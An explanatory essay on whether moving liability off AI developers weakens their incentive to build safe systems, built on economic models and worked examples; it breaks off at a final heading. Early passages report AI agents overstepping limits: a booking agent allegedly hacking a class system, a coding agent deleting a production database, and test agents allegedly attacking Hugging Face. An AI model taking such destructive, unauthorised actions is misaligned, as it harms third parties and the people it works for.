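# Does moving liability off developers weaken their incentive to build safe systems?

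## What does it mean to move liability off a developer?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When an AI system injures someone, several parties may have contributed, and statutes, courts and the companies' contracts determine which of them pays. A liability shield is any rule, contract or company structure that stops a victim from collecting from a party who would otherwise owe the money. Economists have long suspected that a shielded party takes less care, and in late 2026 legislators were still debating whether AI companies should have such shields.

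Suppose a three-person company sells a booking assistant that runs on an AI model rented from a large AI company. A customer asks the assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant breaks into the studio's booking system and, while making room, deletes the records of every branch. Refunds and lost business cost the studio $1 million. The three-person company has $100,000 in the bank and no insurance.

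The large AI company is the developer because it trained the model and decided how to test and release it. The three-person company is the deployer, a business that builds the developer's model into a product or service. The customer is the user. Deployers and users are both "downstream" of the developer. The studio is a third-party victim, since it never bought the assistant or agreed to anyone's terms.

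The case is invented, but its parts resemble reported incidents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a user in Australia whose agent, told to get him into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped a stranger from the class. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the incident record, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Many of the platform's customers are car rental companies, and according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, they could not work without it.

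The deployer can cover a tenth of the studio's loss. The studio bears the other $900,000 unless a court makes someone else pay, because a loss stays with whoever suffers it until the law shifts it to someone else. The same is true when a developer's own test agents do the damage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) observes that the hacked company pays for the cleanup, in discussing an alleged attack by 700 OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. California is suing OpenAI over the alleged attack.

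### What damages are for

The studio's claim would fall under tort law, which lets people sue over an injury even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. The money a court awards, called damages, compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying it gives a company a reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose the booking assistant has a 5% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and the developer could cut that chance to 1% with extra tests costing $10,000 a year. If the developer must pay for the harm, the tests reduce its expected loss from $50,000 a year to $10,000, a saving of $40,000 that far exceeds their cost. If it will never have to pay, the tests save it nothing. Herbosch (2025) similarly argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a company may skip a safety investment if it expects claims to cost less than the investment. He adds that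 companies also care about ethics and reputation, so a developer without liability still has some reason to take care.

Economists tend to treat deterrence as the more important purpose of liability, because lawsuits are a very expensive way to compensate victims. By a number of estimates, administration consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives, and ordinary insurance compensates people for much less. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) argues that if nobody needed an incentive to reduce risk, it would be best to drop liability and let people insure themselves. Many lawyers would disagree, because they think a wrongdoer owes repair whatever the effect on incentives.

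Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Shavell explains that an insurer that cannot observe how careful its customers are will typically cover only part of their losses, so that customers still have some reason to avoid accidents. A complete liability shield is like full insurance coverage, except that the developer pays no premium.

Whether the developer owes anything depends on whether negligence or strict liability applies. Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the court's standard required. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives driving as an example of an activity governed by negligence and blasting with dynamite as an example of one governed by strict liability.

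Negligence is the usual rule, and it already applies to AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that American tort law imposes a duty of reasonable care towards everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, so a developer can owe it to a fitness studio that has never heard of the developer. Strict liability is less likely to apply. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, the studio would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

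Suppose the studio can show that, and that the deployer was at fault too. How much the studio collects then depends on how the law divides liability between the defendants. Joint and several liability lets a victim recover everything the defendants owe from any one of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Under proportionate liability, where each defendant owes only its own share, the rich defendant pays $1,000. Many American states compromise between the two, often with a threshold at 50% or 51% of the fault.

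Vicarious liability makes one party liable for harm done by another because of their relationship. For example, an employer pays for a delivery driver's crash even if the employer did nothing wrong. Shavell lists vicarious liability among the ways to deal with injurers who cannot pay, since it makes another party that had some control over them liable.

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so any blame that a jury would like to put on it has to go to somebody else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people to act as mock jurors and divide the fault in invented AI accidents, and 36% gave some of it to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that the system could not bear fault. In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. The jurors could not blame the developer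 separately, because the researchers left the split between developer and deployer to contract. Still, the result suggests that some liability can move away from the companies behind an AI system even without a liability shield.

### Four routes off the developer

A legislature can move liability by statute. It can grant immunity, which bars the claim outright, or set a cap, which limits how much the victim can recover. It can also channel claims by directing them all to one named party and barring claims against the others. The best-known American immunity for technology companies is Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Van der Merwe and colleagues think an equally broad shield for the leading AI developers would be ill-advised. They are more open to a conditional shield, which protects a company for as long as it follows set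 rules, but they warn that such a company has less reason to do more than the rules require. Supporters can reply that governments get something in return for the shield. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments could offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure.

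A developer can also move liability by contract. Its terms may limit what customers can claim, or require them to indemnify it, which means promising to cover its legal losses. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that providers of AI legal services frequently limit their liability through such terms. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts divide losses between the model's provider and its deployer, not with the person harmed. The studio can therefore still sue the developer, which must then seek reimbursement from the deployer. An indemnity from the three-person company is worth at most $100,000, while one from a large bank could cover the whole loss.

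A developer can also put the risky activity into a separate company. Under limited liability, a company's owners, including a parent company, can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If a subsidiary with $2 million runs the booking agent and causes $50 million of harm, the victims can collect the $2 million. They cannot collect from the parent's other assets unless a court disregards the separation between the companies, which is called veil-piercing. Unlike an indemnity, this arrangement works against people who never signed a contract. But a parent that trained and tested the AI model itself may still be liable for its own negligence, whichever subsidiary sold the product.

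Insolvency can move liability off a developer without anyone planning it, because a court cannot collect more than a party has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. A large developer could easily pay a $1 million claim but might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that damages give a company no financial reason to guard against harm beyond what it could ever pay. Small companies become judgment-proof at much lower damages. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* raises this problem for AI legal services, which early-stage companies with little money often provide.

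The deployer's insolvency, by contrast, does not itself release the developer. If a court finds both at fault and joint and several liability applies, the developer owes the missing $900,000. If a statute has channelled every claim to the deployer, the studio does not recover that money. The same insolvency therefore costs the developer nothing in one legal system and nearly all the damages in another, so the routes have to be considered together.

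### Payment, care and total care

Arguments about liability shields often mix up three questions: whether victims are compensated, whether the developer takes care, and whether the combined care of all parties falls. A shield's effect on safety depends on the last two, so from here on, compensation comes up only where it affects them.

Victims can be compensated without developers having a reason to take care, and developers can have that reason without victims being compensated. A public fund could pay the studio its full $1 million without giving any company a reason to run another test. Conversely, Shavell (2005) notes in the survey *Liability for Accidents* that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses, both sides would have the right incentives, though victims would receive nothing. Ordinary negligence law can also leave victims unpaid. A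 developer that meets the court's standard by running the $10,000 tests owes the studio nothing if the remaining 1% risk comes true, even though the rule gave the developer a reason to run those tests. An unpaid victim is therefore poor evidence that a developer was careless or that anyone shielded it from liability.

A drop in the developer's care also does not always make accidents more likely, because other people can take precautions. The deployer could deny the agent permission to delete records, the user could watch what it does, and the studio could keep backups. PocketOS said it would never have stored the access token that the agent found if it had known the token could delete live data. It also criticised its hosting provider, Railway, for deleting the data without asking for confirmation, heise online reports. Either precaution might have saved the data, whatever the model did.

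This makes total care awkward to measure, because it depends on how much risk the precautions remove and not on how much everyone spends. In the booking assistant example, suppose a new law moves liability from the developer to a deployer that can pay in full. The developer drops its $10,000 tests. The deployer spends $10,000 on staff who review the agent's actions, which cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 5% to 3%. Total spending has not changed, but the risk is now 3% instead of 1%. If the review had cut the risk to 0.5%, the same law would have made the studio safer.

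Much then depends on who can remove the danger. Herbosch argues that this is usually the developer, who controls the training data, model design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. He makes an exception for users who understand the danger, such as a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. Other users can do much less to prevent harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* discusses whether a small business should bear the loss after a prompt injection attack, in which an outsider plants hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. Making that business liable may do little for safety if it doesn't know what to guard against.

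Often, though, no single party can prevent an accident alone. Shavell observes that the older literature's idea of finding the one party who can avoid an accident most cheaply assumes that either side could prevent it alone. Where several parties can each reduce the risk, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a rule that shields any of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little. Even then, a deployer that bears all the liability, and knows that the developer's tests work better than its own review, could give the developer a reason to invest by refusing to buy the model until the developer runs those tests.

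## Does it matter who is liable if everyone can pay?

A deployer that is liable, and can pay, counts the damages it expects to pay as part of the model's cost. It will therefore pay more for a safer model, and the developer can recover its spending on safety through the higher price. If the developer is liable instead, it saves on damages directly by making the model safer. On this argument, moving liability from one to the other changes who pays the victim but not how safe the model is.

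The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, whose 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* discussed a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will agree to build a fence whenever it costs less than the crops it would save, regardless of who the law makes pay for the damage. The law then determines only which of them ends up richer. But Coase thought that bargaining usually has a cost, and that this is a reason legal rules matter in practice.

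A manufacturer and its customers already agree on a price, and customers who might injure themselves will pay extra for a safer product even if the manufacturer isn't liable for their injuries. Guido Calabresi and Roland McKean described how this affects product safety in the 1960s and 1970s, and Koichi Hamada modelled it in 1976, according to the history in Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005). Later models found exceptions when customers misjudge the risk or the manufacturer knows things about the product's safety that customers don't.

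### An $8 test

Suppose a developer licenses an assistant to customers who would each pay $100 for it if they never had to pay for any harm it caused. Without testing, the assistant causes $20 of expected harm to other people per licence. Testing costs the developer $8 per licence and cuts the expected harm to $10, for a net gain of $2.

| Who is liable | Can the customer see the testing? | Price untested / tested | Developer keeps if it does not test | Developer keeps if it tests |
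|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Makes no difference | $100 / $100 | $80 | $82 |
| Customer | Yes | $80 / $90 | $80 | $82 |
| Customer | No | $80 / $80 | $80 | $72 |

A liable developer tests its system because $8 of testing saves it $10 in damages. If a solvent customer is liable instead and can see whether the developer has tested, the customer saves the $10 and will pay $10 more for a licence to a tested system. The developer therefore still tests, and makes as much money as it did when it was liable.

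When the customer cannot see the testing, tested and untested licences sell at the same price, and a developer that tests spends $8 for no return. Customers can work this out, so they assume the assistant is untested and offer $80. The developer skips the tests, although the two companies could have shared another $2 if the developer had been able to prove that it ran them.

The table assumes that the developer can charge customers the full value of the licence to them. If many developers competed, customers would get the extra $2 instead, but tested assistants would still drive out untested ones as long as customers could tell them apart.

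Customers often can't tell how safe an AI model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that full information about companies' risk management is not public, which makes it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Customers do learn about common failures from experience. A deployer that handles thousands of bookings a week will soon know how often the assistant picks the wrong class, but it won't learn that way whether the assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a database. Tests for rare and serious failures are therefore probably the easiest for a developer to skip without customers noticing.

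### When users can take care too

In the $8 example, only the developer could reduce the harm. Hay and Spier study products, such as guns, where both the manufacturer and the owner can. A manufacturer can fit a lock, and an owner can store the gun safely. In the cases they study, the harm falls on third parties, manufacturers compete, and customers can see a product's safety features before they buy.

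Hay and Spier prove that making users alone liable gives the best possible result if users can pay for all the harm they cause. Because users pay for accidents, they handle the product carefully and buy the safety features that are worth their cost. They also buy the product only if it is worth more to them than its full cost, including the expected harm to strangers.

Making the manufacturer liable instead would work less well, because users would have less reason to be careful. The two rules have different effects because customers can see what the manufacturer did, while the manufacturer cannot see or control what customers do after the sale. This difference is smaller for AI, at least when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can watch for some kinds of misuse and cut off a careless deployer.

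Users who cannot pay in full take too little care and prefer cheap, less safe products. For such users, Hay and Spier recommend residual manufacturer liability, under which the user pays as much as it can and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the fitness studio's case, the deployer would pay its $100,000 and the developer the other $900,000. Users still take too little care, but the manufacturer now has the right incentive to make the product safe, and the price reflects the harm. This is the best strict liability rule if users are alike in their wealth and in the harm they tend to cause.

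If users differ, residual liability can distort how much of the product people buy. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of customers harm nobody and value it at $12.99. The other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01, and no customer can pay damages. Without manufacturer liability, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is efficient because even the harmful customers value the product at one cent more than its production cost plus the harm they cause. With residual liability, the manufacturer expects to pay an average of $3 per sale and has to charge $13. The harmless customers stop buying because the price is now one cent above their valuation, and the price rises to $310 for the harmful customers who remain. The example is extreme, and if harmful customers were more sensitive to price than harmless ones, residual liability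 would work better than liability on users alone.

Making the manufacturer pay for harm that users cannot afford to cover can also distort the product when some users are rich, others are poor and the manufacturer cannot tell which is which. The manufacturer pays for accidents caused by poor users, while rich users pay for their own. It would like to charge rich users less, but then poor users would pretend to be rich. Competing manufacturers therefore sell rich users a version with more safety features than are worth their cost, which makes it unattractive to users who will never pay damages. If few users are poor, it is better to leave liability with users alone.

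Hay and Spier show that this second distortion disappears if manufacturers can identify solvent customers and charge them a different price. A gun maker would struggle to do that. An AI developer that sells to businesses could ask them for financial statements or proof of insurance, so the objection seems weaker for AI than for guns.

### A developer whose investment nobody sees

Hay and Spier assume that customers can see how safe a product is. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an expert, such as a doctor, takes advice from an AI system that sometimes hallucinates, meaning it gives a confident answer based on false information. The expert, called the operator, corresponds roughly to a deployer or professional user.

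The doctor must choose between a safe treatment and a risky operation. In De Chiara and colleagues' illustration, the operation is worth 4 to her. If the patient is unsuitable, it also does 20 of harm to the patient and 4 to the doctor's reputation. Thirty per cent of patients are unsuitable, so operating on everyone would gain 4 per patient but lose 7.2 on average. She should therefore not operate without more information.

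The AI system recommends for or against the operation. When it is reliable, the recommendation is correct, and when it hallucinates, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can check a recommendation at a cost of 0.2, and a check exposes 80% of hallucinations. Everyone knows the technology's baseline reliability, but only the developer knows whether it has invested in improving that reliability. The developer first decides whether to invest and sets a price. The doctor then decides whether to buy the system, whether to check its recommendation and whether to operate.

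Under operator liability, the doctor pays for harm to the patient, so she takes all the costs into account when she decides. With the numbers above, she does not use the system if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, she checks its recommendations to operate, and above 89% she follows them without checking. These are also the best choices for society.

Under developer liability, the developer pays for the harm if the doctor follows the system's recommendation. The doctor now risks only her reputation, an average loss of at most 1.2 against a gain of 4, so she operates whenever the system recommends it and never checks. When a doctor has more reputation at stake, De Chiara and colleagues find cases in which she checks too much or avoids operations that would be worth the risk.

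The developer has the opposite incentives. Under operator liability, the price depends on how reliable the doctor thinks the system is, and an investment she cannot see does not change her belief. The developer therefore invests nothing, as the last row of the table shows. Under developer liability, preventing a hallucination may save the developer from paying damages, so it invests, but less than is ideal because it ignores what better advice is worth to the doctor.

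If this doctor is liable, she checks the system but the developer does not improve it. Making the developer liable reverses this. Which rule is better depends on how good the technology already is. Checks catch many errors in an unreliable system, but they catch fewer as the baseline improves, and the developer's investment becomes worth more than the checks. With the same illustrative numbers, operator liability produces more total benefit until the baseline reaches about 65%, and developer liability produces more after that. This is well below the baseline at which a liable doctor would stop checking. For decisions so safe that the doctor would go ahead without any advice, developer liability is always better, since it does not make her less careful.

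A rule meant to get both benefits could make the developer liable only if the doctor has checked. De Chiara and colleagues find that she then checks too often, sometimes just to shift the liability. Once the system is good enough that she stops checking, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing. If neither of them is liable, the result combines the weak checking of one rule with the lack of investment of the other.

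These results depend on the doctor being unable to see the developer's investment. If the doctor could see how reliable the system was, operator liability would lead both the doctor and the developer to make the right choices. The model also assumes that the developer sells only once and has no reputation to protect, so its prediction of zero investment is extreme. A developer that hopes to sell to the same hospital next year has some reason to improve its system even if it isn't liable.

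A contract could also restore the incentive. If the developer promises to cover the customer's losses, it has a reason to prevent them, even if the customer doesn't verify its precautions. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sued them over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this promise could commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. They doubt that such contracts can solve the problem generally, partly because it is difficult to prove whether a user checked the output.

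### What the developer earns from safety

Even if customers can see how safe a model is, the developer may not earn enough from its safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI supply chain with one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. Each deployer then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. In the basic version, only the deployers pay for accidents, but the developer still invests because deployers will pay higher fees for a safer model.

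But the developer receives only part of the value it creates, because deployers also have bargaining power. Suppose the deployer in the $8 example can see the testing, but the two companies negotiate only after the developer has paid for it, and they split the value of the deal equally. Testing raises that value from $80 to $90. The developer would get $5 of the increase after spending $8, so it does not test.

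Making this developer liable would not help. The deal would still be worth $80 or $90 to the two companies together, and the developer would still get half of the difference. Its problem is that it has to pay for the tests before it negotiates, and that would be true whoever was liable to the victim.

A real developer has many deployers as customers, and one round of safety training can benefit all of them, which makes investment more attractive. Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because deployers negotiate separately even though they would collectively gain by paying for more. The deployers themselves tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because of competition.

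Tsoy also finds that if a regulator only moves some of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer passes it on through higher fees, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profit changes. This is Coase's result applied to an AI supply chain. The result requires each deployer to negotiate with the developer over its own safety training as well as the fee, which may be realistic for a bank but hardly for a three-person company that accepts standard terms.

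Adding liability that nobody bore before, instead of shifting existing liability, gives the companies a reason to invest more in safety. But it also makes the product less profitable, so they have less to gain from making it safer. In Tsoy's model, investment rises overall if safety training can prevent most of the accidents in question, and may fall if it cannot.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, that become predictably rarer as developers add training data. It gives no reason to expect that access fees would reward a developer for preventing a disaster.

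### When a rule for deployers makes developers relax

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that setting a minimum safety standard only for deployers can make the final product less safe. They don't study liability, but a developer could reason the same way if only deployers were liable. In their model, a developer brings an AI system to some level of safety, and a deployer that adapts it can add more. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

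Suppose the developer and the deployer face the same costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it contributes nothing. The deployer contributes all 0.49 units itself, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

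That is a small loss of safety, but a weaker standard causes a larger one. On the same assumptions, a minimum of 0.38 also leads the developer to contribute nothing, and the product's safety ends up at 0.38, about a quarter lower than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of their model, however the two companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some, there is a standard that reduces safety in this way.

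Standards for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the final product must reach 1.00, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each company would have liked the other to do more for safety even before the standards, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

A deployer that must pay for all the harm gains from every safety improvement, so liability does not usually work like a minimum standard. Negligence is closer to one, because a deployer that meets the court's standard owes nothing. If courts judged only the deployer and used a fixed standard, a developer might leave the deployer to meet it alone.

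In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for deployers never reduces the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model, which has simpler costs and leaves out detailed bargaining and competition between deployers. When the companies negotiate probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on their shares before the developer invests, so the developer earns nothing extra by making the deployer's task cheaper. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the developer invests, so it can earn more by doing this. Both papers are theoretical, and neither compares its prediction with how AI companies have behaved.

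### When the victim is a stranger

Who is liable makes no difference only if several conditions hold. The liable company must be able to pay for all the harm and must expect victims to collect. If that company is the deployer, it must be able to see how safe the model is and judge the risk correctly. The developer must earn enough from safety to cover the cost of providing it. If the deployer's own care matters, the developer must be able to monitor that care or require it by contract, so that the deployer still has enough reason to be careful when the developer is liable.

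Hidden testing and weak bargaining power can cause problems whoever the victim is, but a customer who might be the victim at least has a reason to want a safe product, whatever the law says. The fitness studio is not a customer, so it cannot pay extra for a tested assistant or refuse to buy an untested one. To strike Coase's bargain, it would have to work out in advance which AI agents might break into its booking system, then pay their developers to test them.

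That leaves the bargain between the developer and the deployer. They have a financial reason to consider the studio's losses only to the extent that they expect the law to make one of them pay. The studio might be unable to prove negligence or identify which component failed, and the deployer might be unable to pay. The law may also hold the wrong person liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the human supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be liable while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

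Harm that the companies do not expect to pay for does not affect the price they agree on. Suppose that victims in the $8 example recover only half of their losses. Testing then saves the liable company $5 but still costs $8, so neither company has a financial reason to pay for it, whichever of them is liable and however much the customer can see.

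## What changes when the liable party cannot pay?

The deployer in the fitness studio case has only $100,000, so losing a $1 million lawsuit would cost it no more than losing a $100,000 one.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects precautions. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the model. Under strict liability, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

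x + p(x) · min(L, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on care. L is the harm an accident would do, and A is the company's assets. After an accident, the company pays the smaller of L and A, so the total is the cost of care plus the expected damages.

A company that can pay in full for the harm it causes keeps spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, which is also the best point for society to stop. A company that can pay only a tenth of the harm stops much earlier, because another dollar of care has to prevent $10 of expected harm before it saves the company $1. Shavell shows that a company with few enough assets takes no care.

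### A $10 billion harm

Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on tests that cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so the tests would bring society an expected net gain of $20 million. Whether the developer would also gain depends on its assets.

| Developer's assets | Expected damages without tests | Expected damages with tests | Saving from tests | Worth $30 million? |
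|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |

For a developer that cannot pay in full, the tests remove a 0.5% chance of losing everything, so they are worth 0.5% of its assets. The tests cost $30 million, so they are worth running if the developer has more than $6 billion. A developer with $7 billion would still run them, even though it could not pay for the whole harm.

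That developer could save money by moving the product into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, if courts treated the two companies as separate. With all its own assets at risk, the developer expects to spend $65 million on tests and damages. The subsidiary would skip the tests and expect to pay $10 million in damages. Hiring a separate company with few assets to do the risky work could have the same effect.

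Some precautions make an accident less harmful without making it less likely, and a company that cannot pay has even less reason to take these. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, find that such a company takes either the ideal amount of this care or none. Suppose a $10 million emergency shutdown system would limit the $10 billion harm to $2 billion, while the chance of an accident stayed at 1%. The system would prevent $80 million of expected harm. But a developer with $1 billion would lose everything in an accident with or without the system, so installing it would save the developer nothing. Even a developer with $2.5 billion, which could pay for the smaller harm in full, would not install the system, because its expected damages would fall by only $5 million, from $25 million to $20 million. The system would save the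 developer more than it costs only if the developer had more than $3 billion.

### Too much activity, too little insurance

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause may also take risks that nobody should take. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

The same can happen with an AI model. Suppose the developer with $1 billion would earn $40 million from releasing its model, before paying for tests or damages, and that nobody else would benefit. The release is a bad idea even with the tests, which cost $30 million and leave $50 million of expected harm. But the developer expects to pay only $10 million in damages without the tests, so it releases the model untested and expects to make $30 million. A law that required the tests would not stop the release, because the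 developer would still expect to make $5 million after spending $30 million on testing and paying an expected $5 million in damages. Shavell makes this point about safety regulation in general, which can require precautions but does not charge a company for the harm that remains.

Companies that cannot pay also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. Without the tests, full cover against the $10 billion harm would cost the developer with $1 billion at least $100 million, and would replace an expected loss of $10 million. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk never buys such cover, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are above a certain level. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell warns that a company may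 then take even less care if its insurer cannot observe its precautions.

### Can a company near insolvency take too much care?

Shavell assumes that taking care does not use up the money available for damages. This is realistic for a driver, who takes care by paying attention to the road, but testing an AI model costs money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, a company at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little.

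A company with assets A that spends x on care has only A − x left for victims to collect. If an accident, which has probability p(x), then bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. Miceli and Segerson explain that each dollar of care therefore costs the company only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, as if the victims were subsidising the care.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm, and spending $2.2 million on care would cut that chance to 40%. The care prevents only $2 million of expected harm, so it is not worth its cost. A company with $20 million would not pay for it, but a company with $9 million would. Without the care, the smaller company expects to lose 60% of its $9 million, or $5.4 million. With the care, it spends $2.2 million and has a 40% chance of losing the remaining $6.8 million, for a total expected loss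 of $4.92 million.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest describe another way this can happen. A shipowner who could not pay for a disaster might save money by carrying no lifeboats. A shipwreck would then cost the owner more, so the owner might spend too much on navigation equipment.

Beard's effect is large only when accidents are likely. In the $10 billion example, the chance of an accident after testing is 0.5%, so a dollar of testing effectively costs the developer 99.5 cents. This lowers the assets a developer must have before testing is worth it from $6 billion to $5.97 billion. The effect might matter for a struggling start-up whose product often causes damage, but it does little to make up for the missing incentive to prevent rare disasters.

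### Strict liability or negligence?

A company that cannot pay in full has a stronger reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose courts would find the developer negligent if it skipped the $30 million tests, but it would owe nothing if it ran them, even if the harm occurred. Running the tests would then remove the whole 1% chance of losing its assets, while under strict liability it removed only half of that chance. The tests are therefore worth 1% of the developer's assets, which exceeds their cost if it has more than $3 billion. A developer with $4 billion would run the tests under negligence but not under strict liability.

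Miceli and Segerson find that negligence keeps this advantage when care costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes instead that strict liability produces more care than negligence in that case. The two findings may be partly compatible. In Miceli and Segerson's model, strict liability can push a nearly solvent company beyond the ideal level of care, while under negligence the company stops at the level the court requires. Strict liability produces more care in that range, but the extra care costs more than the harm it prevents.

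The advantage of negligence also depends on courts knowing which tests a careful developer would have run, and on victims being able to prove that the defendant didn't run them. Negligence does less to discourage risky releases, because a developer that meets the standard of care pays for none of the remaining harm. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, sees this as an advantage and argues that negligence suits general-purpose AI models better than the alternatives, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

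Neither rule gives a company much reason to take care if it is too poor to be worth suing. When Miceli and Segerson add legal costs to their model, they assume the company pays its own lawyers before the victim receives anything. If the studio and the deployer would each spend $50,000 on a trial, their combined legal costs would equal the deployer's entire $100,000. The studio would have no reason to sue, so the deployer could skip precautions without expecting to pay anything.

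### When even a rich developer cannot pay

Even a large developer cannot pay in full if the harm is big enough. In 2026, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, gave the example of someone using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, or 16% of the damage, and concluded that a company has little incentive to prevent such a catastrophe if prevention is costly today.

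In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes the example and replies that the incentive is too small but still substantial. Baker assumes that a company worth $800 billion would go bankrupt once it owed $400 billion, because much of its value depends on staying in business. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million, but the company counts only $40 million of that, or 8%.

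In Baker's illustrative model, the company spends $13.3 million on safety, more than a third of the $35.2 million that society would want it to spend. Its spending does not fall to 8% of the ideal because the first precautions usually achieve the most. The smaller sum cuts the chance of the attack by 78% and the larger one by 98%, so the company leaves about 12 times as much risk as it would at the ideal level. These figures depend on how quickly Baker assumes that extra spending becomes less effective.

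Ball is more pessimistic about how companies behave in practice. He argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that managers tend to ignore such extreme costs instead of investing to prevent them. His later essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) argues that catastrophic risks often require deliberate regulation. A developer might also expect the government to rescue it, which would reduce what it stands to lose. Trout calls this "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

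People who want more liability for developers accept that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any AI company could pay, and proposes that the other leading developers cover the shortfall. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which argues for strict liability, concedes that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer. After a severe enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts in which to sue.

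Courts could partly avoid the problem by making developers pay for catastrophic risks that a smaller accident reveals. The research institute LawAI gives the example of an AI system that injures 100 people in a clinical trial, causing each $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk would be $2 billion. A court could add $20 million in punitive damages to each victim's award, which would make the developer pay the $2 billion while it still could. This works only if the developer causes a smaller accident first and the court can estimate the chance of the larger one.

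### What a shield removes

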